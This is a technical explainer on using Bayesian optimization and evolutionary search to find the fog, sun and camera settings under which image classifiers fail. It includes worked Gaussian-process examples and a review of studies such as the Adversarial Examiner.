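# Bayesian optimization and evolutionary search for worst-case weather, lighting and rendering parameters

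## The search problem: parameters, limits and the score

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier that identifies a road sign correctly at noon in clear air may misclassify the same sign in fog, against a low sun, or from a camera turned slightly to one side. Each of these is a parametric perturbation, a change to the image controlled by a few numbers, such as the density of the fog, the height of the sun or the angle of the camera. People who test or train image models often want to find the values at which the model performs worst.

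Finding the worst-case setting is an optimization problem in which each trial requires producing an image and running the model on it. The software that produces the image usually gives no indication of how to change the settings next. Bayesian optimization, evolution strategies such as CMA-ES, and genetic algorithms are well-known methods for such problems. They all try some settings, score each one, and use the scores so far to decide what to try next. How well they work depends heavily on which settings the search may try and how those settings are scored, both of which are chosen before the search begins.

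Most of the discussion can use one example, a scene with a stop sign beside a road and three parameters. Fog density runs from 0 (clear air) to 0.6, on a scale where 1 hides the sign completely. The sun is between 5° and 75° above the horizon. The camera's yaw, its turn to left or right, stays within 30° of straight ahead. These ranges are illustrative, but such controls exist in practice. For example, CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, stores fog density and the sun's altitude as decimal numbers.

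### The inner maximization

In symbols, the search for the worst setting is

$$\max_{s \in S} \; L\big(f(g(x,s)),\, y\big).$$

Here $x$ is the scene with its stop sign, $s$ is one setting (a list of three numbers), and $S$ is the set of all settings the tester allows. The function $g$ turns the scene and the setting into an image, and the classifier $f$ takes that image and returns a number for each class. The true class $y$ is "stop", and the loss $L$ grows as the classifier's prediction gets worse. Shu, Liu and colleagues proposed this kind of evaluation in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (2020). They average the worst-case loss over objects, whereas an ordinary benchmark averages the loss over a fixed set of pictures.

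Training against the worst case wraps a second optimization around the first:

$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{s \in S} \; L\big(f_w(g(x_i,s)),\, y_i\big),$$

where $w$ stands for the classifier's weights, $f_w$ for the classifier with those weights, and $N$ for the number of training examples. The maximization now sits inside the minimization, hence its name, the inner maximization. Each example has its own worst setting, and that setting can move whenever the weights change. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, set up training in this form for natural changes such as snow on a street sign. They point out that the older kind of adversarial training, against faint pixel noise, is the special case $g(x,s) = x + s$ with a cap on the size of $s$. The difference in dimension is enormous, though. Pixel noise on a colour picture of 224 by 224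 pixels has 150,528 values to choose, and the stop sign has three. A search that learns only one number per trial would be close to hopeless in the first case and is quite reasonable in the second.

### Why there is usually no gradient

The standard way to raise a loss is to follow its gradient, the list of slopes that says how the loss changes as each parameter moves a little. Writing $I = g(x,s)$ for the image, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

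$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial s}.$$

A tester who has the classifier's weights can compute the first factor, how the loss changes with each pixel, by backpropagation. The second factor, how each pixel changes with fog, sun or yaw, has to come from the program that generates the image, and most such programs cannot compute it.

Ordinary 3D renderers decide which surface each pixel shows, and that decision changes abruptly when an edge crosses the pixel, so the renderers are not differentiable. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) faced this problem with OpenGL, the common graphics interface. It also tried a differentiable renderer, which smooths out these jumps, but the images were poorer and rendering was several orders of magnitude slower. The situation has improved since then, but perhaps less than one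 would expect. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Unreal game engine underneath CARLA is still non-differentiable, while differentiable renderers such as Mitsuba and PyTorch3D lack complex weather. Its own system joins Unreal to Mitsuba so that gradients can reach the texture on an object's surface, but it takes the weather from nine presets.

Some obstacles to using gradients are unrelated to geometry. The choice between rain and snow is discrete, so it has no slope. JPEG compression rounds its coefficients, and a rounding function is flat except where it jumps. Closed software returns only the finished image. Shu and colleagues rendered their objects in Blender and assumed no differentiability from the start.

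Gradients are available for simpler changes. Adjustments to the brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and rotation of a finished photograph follow smooth formulas. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that use gradients to adjust those parameters step by step to increase the loss, clipping each value to its interval. Gradients can also be computed through a neural network that has learned to add a weather effect to photographs, as in the work of Robey and colleagues. Following a gradient can still lead to a poor local peak.

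When no gradient is available, the search has to be derivative-free, which means it optimizes using only the scores of the points it has tried. Its effort is measured in queries. Each query tries one setting by producing the image, running the model and reading the score, and the query budget is the number of queries allowed for one example. Trying every combination of settings is rarely feasible. Twenty levels for each of the sign's three parameters already require 8,000 queries for a single image. Shu and colleagues searched nine parameters, which would require 512 billion queries at twenty levels each.

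### Limits that keep the label true

The maximization can select any setting in $S$, so $S$ must exclude settings at which "stop" is no longer a fair answer. In dense enough fog, for example, any classifier or driver would fail. Shu and colleagues require that a human still judge the label correct for every $s$ in $S$. They keep the point light at or above 0.3 of its maximum energy, so the object never goes quite dark, and they keep the camera between 1 and 5 units away. However, they let camera elevation range from straight below to straight above, which seems to conflict with their rule. They report that barrels and bowls were among the easier classes to break because both look like a generic round shape from underneath. A person might do no better from that view, in which case the search has found a flaw in $S$ rather than in the model.

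Sometimes the limit on one parameter depends on another. Alcorn and colleagues kept the centre of each object inside the camera's frame, so the permitted sideways shift grows with distance. With their lens, it is about 1.4 units at a distance of 10 and 2.9 at a distance of 20. Similarly, the yaw at which the stop sign leaves the picture depends on where the sign stands. Legibility also depends on combinations of parameters. Fog of 0.6 may leave the sign readable at midday from straight ahead, but unreadable with the sun at 5° and the camera turned by 30°. Checking each range separately misses such combinations, and a worst-case search moves toward these corners of the search space. Someone can look at all eight corners with three parameters, but nine parameters make 512.

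Varying one condition at a time would avoid this problem but would miss real failures. *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of person detectors for aerial search-and-rescue images, applied synthetic corruptions one at a time and lists this as a limitation, because a real flood at night combines several.

The program that produces the image can also make the label wrong on its own. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, rendered car interiors and put questions about them to models that read both images and text. They considered using generative image editors to make the renders more realistic, but in preliminary trials the editors moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera. A renderer at least produces the scene that the parameters specify. To see whether failures on rendered scenes carried over to real ones, the team rebuilt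 53 scenes in a real car. Three annotators judged that every rebuilt scene matched its render, and the tested system was right on both or wrong on both in 89% of the feature-by-feature comparisons. A rendered failure is therefore good evidence of a real one, but still worth checking.

### Putting unlike parameters on one scale

Many search methods rely on distances between settings, and a distance means little until the parameters share a scale. In raw units, the step from clear air to the thickest permitted fog is 0.6, less than a single degree of yaw. The usual remedy maps each parameter to the interval from 0 to 1,

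$$u_i = \frac{s_i - \text{low}_i}{\text{high}_i - \text{low}_i},$$

which turns the three ranges into a unit cube. A step of 0.1 along an edge then means 0.06 of fog density, 7° of sun elevation or 6° of yaw. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, do this for rotation, shift and scaling of photographs, with the unaltered photograph at the centre of the cube.

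Rescaling still requires a choice of which quantity to scale. ASAM's *8.10 Environment actors*, part of a standard for describing driving scenarios, specifies fog by visual range, the distance at which one can still see. Visual range is roughly the inverse of density. If it can lie between 20 and 1,000 metres, uniform draws in metres put about 8% of the trials below 100 metres, while uniform draws in density put about 82% there. The permitted range of fog is the same either way, but a search with a small budget would test a very different sample of it.

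Angles that cover the full circle need a different encoding. If the sun's compass direction were a fourth parameter, 1° and 359° would give nearly the same light but sit at opposite ends of the unit interval. Alcorn and colleagues replaced each rotation angle $\theta$ with the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, which removes the jump between 0° and 360° but increased their pose parameters from six to nine. The stop sign's yaw doesn't need this change because it is limited to 30° either way.

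Categorical parameters fit the cube worst. Coding rain, snow and dust as 0, 0.5 and 1 puts snow halfway between rain and dust, which is meaningless. Ordered levels such as low, medium and high light cause less trouble, but even an ordered scale can include a categorical value. The cloudiness scale in the ASAM standard counts eighths of the sky from 0 to 8, then uses 9 for a sky obscured by fog. Sorokin and Friedl map every feature to the unit interval regardless of type and add constraints to rule out meaningless combinations, such as a luggage colour in a car without luggage. Some problems have only categorical parameters. *AutoODD* (2025) tested a system that spots other aircraft under five of them (time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather), which give 1,440 combinations with no natural distance between them.

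### The same setting, two different scores

Snowflakes fall in random places, and some renderers estimate light by random sampling, so a single setting can produce different images and different scores. If $\xi$ denotes the random part, the image is $g(x,s,\xi)$. The tester can fix $\xi$ by fixing the random seed, which makes the score repeatable, but the search may then find a setting that is bad for only one arrangement of flakes. Averaging the score over several values of $\xi$ reduces this risk but requires more queries per setting, and the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of values. In a harsher test, the tester searches over $\xi$ as well, to find the worst arrangement of flakes along with the worst weather.

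Noise tends to make the worst setting found look worse than it is. If 100 settings were equally bad for the model, and each score had an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest score would be on average about $2.5\sigma$ above the true value. Averaging the scores from a few new queries at that setting gives an unbiased estimate.

Simulators can also vary when no randomness was requested. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, repeated identical runs in CARLA and saw the positions of vehicles and pedestrians deviate from their mean by up to 59 cm. The deviation stayed within their tolerance of 1 cm only when the load on the computer was 75% or less and the run ended at the first collision. They suspect the cause is the order in which parallel tasks finish,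 and they argue that rounding errors alone would repeat exactly. A still picture of a sign has fewer sources of variation than a traffic scene, but it still has some. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists image acquisition and processing among the sources of variation in a camera-guided robot. Different simulators may also disagree with each other. The method in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each test in more than one simulator and steers the search towards failures on which they agree.

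The model under test can also be a source of noise. Sorokin and Friedl repeatedly fed their system identical inputs, found its outputs over 90% consistent, and decided to search without correcting for this noise. That seems reasonable for a coarse count of failures, but probably not for ranking two settings whose scores differ by a few percent.

### Three scores for one stop sign

The score is the only information the search gets about the classifier. It could be whether the predicted label has flipped, the probability the classifier assigns to the true class, or the margin, which is the value for the true class minus the highest value for any wrong class. The following numbers are invented but plausible.

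| Fog | Sun | Yaw | Probability of "stop" | Best wrong class | Label flipped | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60° | 0° | 0.98 | 0.01 | no | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 30° | 10° | 0.55 | 0.40 | no | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 20° | 0.42 | 0.22 | no | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 10° | 10° | 0.45 | 0.48 | yes | −0.03 |

The first three settings have the same label, although the second is near failure and the first is far from it. A score based only on the label is flat almost everywhere as fog, sun and yaw vary, and it jumps at the boundary of the failing region. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) describe the same step function for pixel attacks in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, and note that small test steps give no information because they don't change the label. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) uses the term neutrality for this kind of landscape,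 where a move changes the position but not the score.

On such terrain, every query returns the same value until the first failure, so the scores cannot guide the search, and the method might as well have chosen all its points beforehand. Suppose a fraction $p$ of $S$ makes the classifier fail and nobody knows where. If every point has the same chance $p$ of lying in the failing region, any list of $k$ points hits it with probability at most $kp$, while independent random draws hit it with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 1\%$ and $k = 50$, these probabilities are 50% and about 40%. A better method could therefore gain at most about 10 percentage points over random draws, and it would do so by spreading its points out, which requires no scores.

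Using the probability of the true class as the score removes the flatness. The probability drops from 0.98 to 0.55 between the first two rows, and a search method can use this drop. Shu and colleagues used this score. However, it does not show where failure begins. In the table, the lowest probability of "stop", 0.42, belongs to a correct answer because the remaining probability is scattered over many classes, while 0.45 belongs to a wrong one. The score also saturates. A confident classifier may give the true class 0.9999 at one setting and 0.999 at another, and any noise hides the difference. Taking the logarithm, as the usual cross-entropy loss does, stretches the scale but leaves the order of the settings unchanged, so the score still does not show where failure begins.

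The margin fixes the first weakness because it is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, which is why Wang and colleagues minimize it. It also resists saturation when computed on the logits, the raw class values before they become probabilities. With two classes, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 correspond to margins of about 6.9 and 9.2. The margin on logits looks like the best default of the three for a classifier whose outputs are available. Object detectors may return no box at all, so they need a smoothed score. In the version that Cheng and colleagues write down, the score stops decreasing once the margin falls below a chosen value $-\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, every failure gets the same score, which is fine for finding any failure but makes it impossible to search for the worst one.

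Some commercial models return only a label. Cheng and colleagues still get a graded score from such models by choosing a direction away from the original image and measuring the distance at which the label changes. The same method works for fog, sun and yaw parameters, but measuring each distance takes a series of queries. Once two points bracket the boundary, halving the gap between them ten times locates the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original gap.

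### Near one picture, or across the whole range

A tester may start from a particular photograph and ask whether slightly thicker fog would make the classifier fail, or may ask about every setting in $S$. Pixel attacks are of the first type. Shu and colleagues observe that these attacks start from zero noise and stay close to it, whereas a rendered scene has no natural sun or camera position to start from. In the stop sign's unit cube, a neighbourhood that reaches 0.1 in each direction from an interior point fills 0.8% of the volume. It is far easier to search thoroughly than the whole cube, but the result applies only to that neighbourhood.

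The two questions can have very different answers for one model. Alcorn and colleagues found a yaw change of about 10° that broke a correct classification. For the median object, the classifier was right on only 3.09% of random poses drawn from the whole range of positions and rotations. That range includes buses lying on their roofs, so how much this figure matters depends on which poses the system will encounter. Global search can also expose failures that a local search would be unlikely to reach. Shu and colleagues trained a classifier on views within 30° of eye level, then searched from straight below to straight above. The failures they found formed two clusters, one at each end of that range. A search confined to small changes around an eye-level picture would have stayed within the range of views used in training.

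### Any failure, or the worst one

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification as finding any disturbance that makes the system violate its specification, and distinguishes it from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. Falsification can stop at the first failure. If a fraction $p$ of settings fail, random sampling takes $1/p$ queries on average to find one, which is about one query for the poses of Alcorn and colleagues and a thousand where one setting in a thousand fails. A guided search helps much only in the second case, and there it needs a graded score. For collision avoidance, the survey's example is the miss distance, which is how close two vehicles came to each other.

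In Sorokin and Friedl's experiments, the definition of failure strongly affected both the failure rate and the benefit of guided search. They score each rendered scene by the weighted share of questions the model answers correctly. When a single wrong answer counted as a failure, GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model from 2025, failed on 71.7% of random scenes and 88.2% of scenes generated by a genetic algorithm. When a failure required a score of 0.8 or less, the rates were 1.8% and 10.5%. With the same model and parameters, the genetic algorithm's failure rate was therefore about 1.2 times that of random sampling under the first definition and nearly 6 times under the second.

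Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation the evaluation tries, so one failure is enough to exclude an example. If the labels in $S$ are valid, a weak search can only overestimate robust accuracy, because it misses failures.

No finite list of scores can confirm that a search has solved the inner maximization unless something limits how fast the score can change between the tried points. Wang and colleagues rely on such a limit. If the margin cannot fall faster than a known rate, the queried points bound it everywhere else, and a bound above zero proves that no setting in $S$ breaks the model on that image. They estimate the rate from the queries, so the bound can be wrong if the estimate is too low. Without such a limit, one can only give the probability that the search reached some worst fraction of $S$. Among $k$ random draws,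 the chance that at least one falls in the worst 1% of $S$ is $1 - 0.99^k$, which passes 95% at 299 draws. If the peak is sharp, a setting in the worst 1% may still score far below the true maximum.

Even an exact solution to the inner maximization gives only one point in the parameter space. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as the main drawback of falsification methods, which tend to settle on one failure and leave the others unexplored. If a system fails on the stop sign both in thick fog and under a low sun, a search that finds the fog failure will keep refining the fog settings. Sorokin and Friedl therefore gave their genetic algorithm a second score that measures how much a scene differs from those already tried.

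## Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process

Bayesian optimization uses the scores from all previous queries to choose the next setting, whereas random search ignores them. After each query, it fits a surrogate model, a fast statistical model of how the score varies with fog, sun and yaw, and uses it to pick the next setting. This takes extra computing time but no extra queries. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends the method for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate, have fewer than 20 inputs and allow a few hundred evaluations. The stop-sign search has only three inputs, but rendering and classifying each image may take a second or less, so the surrogate's running time matters more than in a typical application.

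### The loop

A search for one scene runs as follows.

1. Query a few settings spread over $S$, often at random.
2. Fit the surrogate to every score so far. For any untried setting it gives a predicted score and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Combine those two numbers into an acquisition function, which rates how useful each setting would be as the next query, and find the setting with the highest rating.
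4. Render that setting, run the classifier and record the score.
5. Go back to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

Step 3 is also an optimization problem, but it doesn't require rendering any images. The surrogate has a simple formula, so it has a gradient even when the renderer does not, and Frazier maximizes the acquisition function with an ordinary gradient method. With three parameters, one could instead evaluate the acquisition function at several thousand points and pick the best.

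At the end, the search can return either the queried setting with the highest observed score or the setting with the highest predicted score. The second choice makes sense when scores are noisy, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the setting's true score.

### Predicting the score at an untried setting

The surrogate is nearly always a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown scores at all settings as jointly normal. Before any query, every setting has the same mean and variance. The kernel $k(s,s')$ gives the covariance between the scores at two settings, and it is large when the settings are close together. Each query reveals one score, and conditioning on that score updates the distribution of all the others.

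Suppose the search has queried $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and stored the scores in a list $\mathbf v$. Let $K$ be the table of kernel values between every pair of queried settings, $\mathbf k(s)$ the list of kernel values between a new setting $s$ and each queried one, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the noise. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction at $s$ has mean and variance

$$\mu_n(s) = \mathbf k(s)^\top (K+\tau^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf v,$$

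$$\sigma_n^2(s) = k(s,s) - \mathbf k(s)^\top (K+\tau^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf k(s).$$

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the scores so far. The posterior variance starts at its prior value and shrinks near queried settings. For a fixed kernel, it depends only on which settings were queried, not on their scores.

The kernel encodes how smooth the score should be. Two choices dominate, and both use a scaled distance $r$ in which each parameter has its own length scale $\ell_i$:

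$$r^2=\sum_i \frac{(s_i-s_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}.$$

The squared-exponential kernel is $k = \sigma_f^2\,e^{-r^2/2}$, where $\sigma_f^2$ is the prior variance. The Matérn family has an additional parameter $\nu$ for roughness, and its most common member, with $\nu=5/2$, is

$$k=\sigma_f^2\left(1+\sqrt5\,r+\tfrac53 r^2\right)e^{-\sqrt5\,r}.$$

At a distance of one length scale, the correlation is 0.61 under the squared-exponential kernel and 0.52 under this Matérn kernel. The kernels differ more in smoothness. Functions drawn from the squared-exponential model have derivatives of every order, which is a strong assumption about a neural network's response to fog. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) explains that a smaller $\nu$ allows rougher functions and that the Matérn kernel approaches the squared-exponential one as $\nu$ grows.

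### Choosing the next query

A search that always queried the highest predicted score could stay near the first bad setting it found. If it always queried the most uncertain setting, it would map the whole cube and spend most of its budget on harmless weather. An acquisition function trades these off. The upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(s)=\mu_n(s)+\lambda\,\sigma_n(s).$$

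A larger weight $\lambda$ sends the search further into untested regions.

Expected improvement (EI) is the average amount by which a new query would beat the highest score so far, $v^*$, counting a failure to beat it as zero. With $\Delta=\mu_n(s)-v^*$,

$$\mathrm{EI}(s)=\Delta\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_n(s)}\right)+\sigma_n(s)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_n(s)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density. Frazier traces this rule to Močkus in 1975 and calls it the most commonly used. It has no weight to tune. Thompson sampling, a third rule, draws one random function from the fitted model and queries the point where that function is highest.

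### Fog by hand

Suppose only the fog density varies, on a scale from 0 (clear air) to 1 (the thickest fog allowed). The score is the negative of the margin, so a positive score means a misclassification. The Gaussian process has prior mean 0, prior variance 1 and a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 0.2, and the scores are observed without noise. Two queries have returned scores of −0.5 at fog 0.1 and 0.8 at fog 0.5.

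The two queried points are 0.4 apart, or two length scales, so their correlation is $e^{-2}\approx0.135$. Solving the two equations in $K^{-1}\mathbf v$ gives weights of −0.62 and 0.88, and the predicted mean at any density $s$ is

$$\mu(s) = -0.62\,k(s,0.1)+0.88\,k(s,0.5).$$

At fog 0.7 the kernel values are 0.011 and 0.607, which gives a posterior mean of 0.53. At fog 0.9 they are 0.0003 and 0.135, and the posterior mean is 0.12, close to the prior mean. The variance formula gives the standard deviations.

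| Fog | Mean | Standard deviation | UCB, weight 2 | UCB, weight 3 | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 2.11 | 2.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 2.10 | 3.09 | 0.14 |

Between these two candidates, UCB narrowly picks 0.7 with weight 2 but picks 0.9 with weight 3. Expected improvement picks 0.7. Over the full range of densities, the choices are closer together. UCB peaks near 0.77 with weight 2 and near 0.82 with weight 3, and expected improvement peaks near 0.69.

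Suppose the search queries 0.7 and the score is 1.1, higher than predicted. After the update, the mean at 0.9 rises from 0.12 to 0.60, because thicker fog now looks more dangerous. The standard deviation there drops from 0.99 to 0.74, and would have dropped by the same amount for any score.

Weights of 2 and 3 are realistic. Srinivas and colleagues proved that UCB's average shortfall from the true maximum goes to zero if the kernel is correct and the weight grows slowly with the number of queries. They also tested the rule on random functions with the same kernel and length, using 1,000 candidate points between 0 and 1. The weight required by their theorem is about 4.4 at the first query and 6.7 at the 500th. The search did better when they divided the squared weight by five, which lowers these weights to about 2.0 and 3.0. The guarantee is hard to apply to a classifier because nobody knows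 the correct kernel for its response to fog.

### When the length scale is wrong

The example assumed a length of 0.2. With a length of 0.05 and the same two scores, the Gaussian process would predict a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at both 0.7 and 0.9, as if the search had made no queries. With a length of 1, it would predict a mean of 1.79 at 0.9, more than twice the highest observed score, with a standard deviation of only 0.20, which is too small to be justified by two scores.

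In practice the software chooses the length scales from the data, usually by maximizing the likelihood, which is the probability density the model assigns to the observed scores. Without noise its logarithm is

$$-\tfrac12\,\mathbf v^\top K^{-1}\mathbf v-\tfrac12\log\det K-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

The first term penalizes a kernel under which the observed scores would be surprising, and the second penalizes a kernel flexible enough to fit almost anything. With few queries, the best-fitting length scale can be unreasonable. In the fog example, the scores have opposite signs, so any positive correlation between them makes them less likely, and the best-fitting length scale is zero. Frazier describes two remedies. One puts a prior on the length scales to discourage unreasonable values, and the other averages the predictions over many plausible length scales instead of using only one. A few more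 initial queries also help.

Each parameter has its own length scale, so the fit also indicates which parameters affect the score. If the fitted length scale for yaw is much longer than the permitted range, yaw has hardly affected the score so far. Yaw may really have little effect, or the first few queries may have missed the angles at which the sign becomes hard to read.

### Jumps in the score

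A classifier's score can change quickly when one feature of the sign disappears. Suppose the two queries had returned −0.5 at fog 0.50 and 0.8 at fog 0.52. With the squared-exponential kernel and a length of 0.2, the model can fit such a steep rise only as part of a much larger one. It predicts a score of about 8 at fog 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With the Matérn kernel with $\nu=3/2$, which permits rougher functions, it predicts about 2.7 from the same data, which is still too high, but by much less.

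Refitting the length scale would soon rule out the prediction of 8, but it can also produce a short length scale for the whole range, including places where the score is smooth. *Adv3D*, a 2023 study that searches for object shapes that make self-driving software fail, accepts this drawback.

*Adv3D* (2023) uses a product of Matérn kernels, one for each of its five parameters, with $\nu=3/2$ and a length scale of 0.1, because its scores are not smooth even locally. Two settings that differ by one length scale in all five parameters have a correlation of only about 0.03, so each query improves the model's predictions mainly in a small neighbourhood.

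Detection performance can decline more smoothly in fog, at least on average. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested a drone detector trained without fog at ten fog levels. Its mean average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, fell steadily from 0.567 in clear air to 0.022 at the highest level. A smooth surrogate could follow that curve, but a standard kernel uses one length scale throughout, and the curve's steepness varies a lot. The score dropped by 0.251 between fog levels 0.05 and 0.08, but by only 0.025 between 0.11 and 0.14. These scores are also averages over a whole dataset, whereas the inner maximization deals with a single image, on which detection can fail much more abruptly.

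Pass/fail scores need a different model, because a normal distribution fits them poorly. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026) uses one to tune the brightness and scale changes in the training images of a drone's landing system. The drone attempts several landings for each configuration, and the surrogate models the number of successes. A Gaussian process describes a hidden quantity $f$, and $\Phi(f)$ turns it into a probability of success. The same model would suit snow, with each setting rendered under ten random arrangements of flakes and the misclassifications counted. The formulas for the mean and variance no longer hold exactly under this model, so the software has to approximate both.

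### The cubic cost

An exact fit requires solving a system of equations with one row per query. The usual method, a Cholesky decomposition, takes about $n^3/3$ arithmetic operations for $n$ queries, so doubling the number of queries multiplies the operations per fit by eight.

The computational overhead is manageable for one scene and a modest budget. At 500 queries, one decomposition takes about 42 million operations, which a laptop does in milliseconds. Fitting the length scales repeats the decomposition for every candidate length, perhaps a hundred times per refit, and maximizing the acquisition function adds more work, but the total should still be seconds per query or less. At 10,000 queries, a single decomposition takes 8,000 times as long as at 500, and exact fitting becomes impractical. The overhead also matters in settings such as adversarial training, where there are many scenes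 and each needs its own surrogate.

Other searches don't fit a Gaussian process. For example, the method in *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (2024) repeatedly divides the parameter space into thirds and queries the promising regions more densely.

### Many parameters

Distances between points grow with the number of parameters. In a unit cube with $D$ dimensions, the average squared distance between two random points is $D/6$. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 0.5, the correlation at that distance is $e^{-D/3}$, which is 0.37 for three parameters, 0.05 for nine and 0.0003 for 24. When correlations are that small, a query provides almost no information about the rest of the cube. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) found that with this length scale and 24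 dimensions, the model treated even 5,000 uniformly spread points as nearly independent.

Hvarfner and colleagues proved that, in such a search, expected improvement tends to prefer a point close to the best one so far if the model has no information away from its data and the best score is above the prior mean. The search then behaves much like a local search, whereas many researchers had expected it to waste its queries on the edges of the space, where uncertainty is greatest.

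Older remedies restrict the problem. Some assume that only a few parameters, or a few combinations of them, affect the score. Others assume the score is a sum of functions that each depend on a few parameters. A third group searches a small region around the best point so far and moves or resizes the region as it goes. A fourth changes the geometry so that the edges of the cube take up less of the space.

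Newer work mostly keeps the ordinary Gaussian process and changes the length scales. Hvarfner and colleagues use a prior that favours longer length scales as the number of dimensions rises, which keeps distant points correlated. They report that this simple change beat specialized methods on several real-world problems. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) attributes poor performance in high dimensions to the starting length scales. If the fit starts from a length scale of 1 in hundreds of dimensions, nearly all the correlations are close to zero, the gradient of the likelihood vanishes, and the length scales stay at their starting values. Better starting values solve the problem without a special prior, and the Matérn kernel is less prone to it. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding High-Dimensional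 Bayesian Optimization* (2025) and find that plain maximum likelihood is enough once the fit avoids vanishing gradients. They also find that methods that encourage local search do better.

*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) goes further and replaces the flexible kernel with a modified linear one, which performs about as well as the most sophisticated methods. The resulting model is nearly linear, so doing well on the benchmarks may not require a detailed model of the function. These changes should make little difference for a stop sign with three parameters, but they begin to matter when a tester adds several lamps, weather effects and camera settings.

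### Shrinking pixel attacks

The dimension problem is extreme for attacks that change individual pixels. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019) solve it in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* by searching over a coarse grid of changes and enlarging the result to full size. For photographs, they tried between 48 and 972 dimensions. The largest grid has 18 by 18 cells in each of three colour channels, so each cell covers roughly 12 by 12 pixels. Bayesian model selection can also choose the size of the grid during the attack.

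*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) attacks models that return only a label, and also searches among low-dimensional wave patterns. Because every failed attempt scores −1 and the attack stops at the first success, the surrogate is fitted only to identical scores and can do little except keep new queries away from old ones. Much of the method's advantage over earlier attacks must therefore come from the smaller search space. Later attacks also search a smaller space, the latent space of a generative model, where each point is a short list of numbers from which the model produces an image.

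*Black-Box Bayesian Adversarial Attack with Transferable Priors* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) combines a latent-space search with information from attacks on other models. *ATLAS-AL* (2026) limits its search to a small region that adapts as the attack proceeds. Parametric perturbations don't need to be compressed first, because fog, sun and yaw are already described by a few numbers.

### The Adversarial Examiner

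Shu and colleagues ran the best-known test of Bayesian optimization on rendering parameters. Their Adversarial Examiner searched Blender renders of 3D objects from the ShapeNet library for the lowest true-class probability. They trained two classifiers, AlexNet and the newer ResNet34, on ten random renders of each object. For each of 55 classes, they then tested the object that the classifier recognized with the highest probability.

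Twelve parameters define a render. The researchers fixed the sun's three angles at random values and searched the other nine parameters: the sun's energy; a point light's energy, distance and two position angles; and the camera's distance, two position angles and rotation. The Bayesian examiner used a Gaussian process with UCB and started from two random settings, which is very few for nine parameters.

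The other examiner used reinforcement learning. A small neural network picked one of 100 levels for each factor in turn, and training raised the probability of choices that led to high losses. Both examiners ran for 500 steps. The table gives the average probability of the true class, so lower numbers mean a more successful search.

| Classifier | Examiner | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
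|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimization | 64% | 55% | 48% | 46% |
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69% | 69% | 39% | 13% |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimization | 60% | 44% | 30% | 25% |
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64% | 66% | 19% | 2% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that Bayesian optimization finds weaknesses sooner, but that reinforcement learning eventually gives the harsher evaluation. The first claim is better supported than the second.

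The goal is to find the maximum loss over all settings, but the published algorithm returns the loss at the last step. UCB keeps trying uncertain settings, so its 500th query may use harmless lighting even if its 200th fooled the classifier completely. The reinforcement-learning network gradually concentrates on bad settings, so its last choice is usually one of its worst. The 46% is therefore an upper limit, and the figure for the worst setting the Bayesian examiner found could be far lower. Reporting the result for the worst query so far would have fixed this without rendering any extra images.

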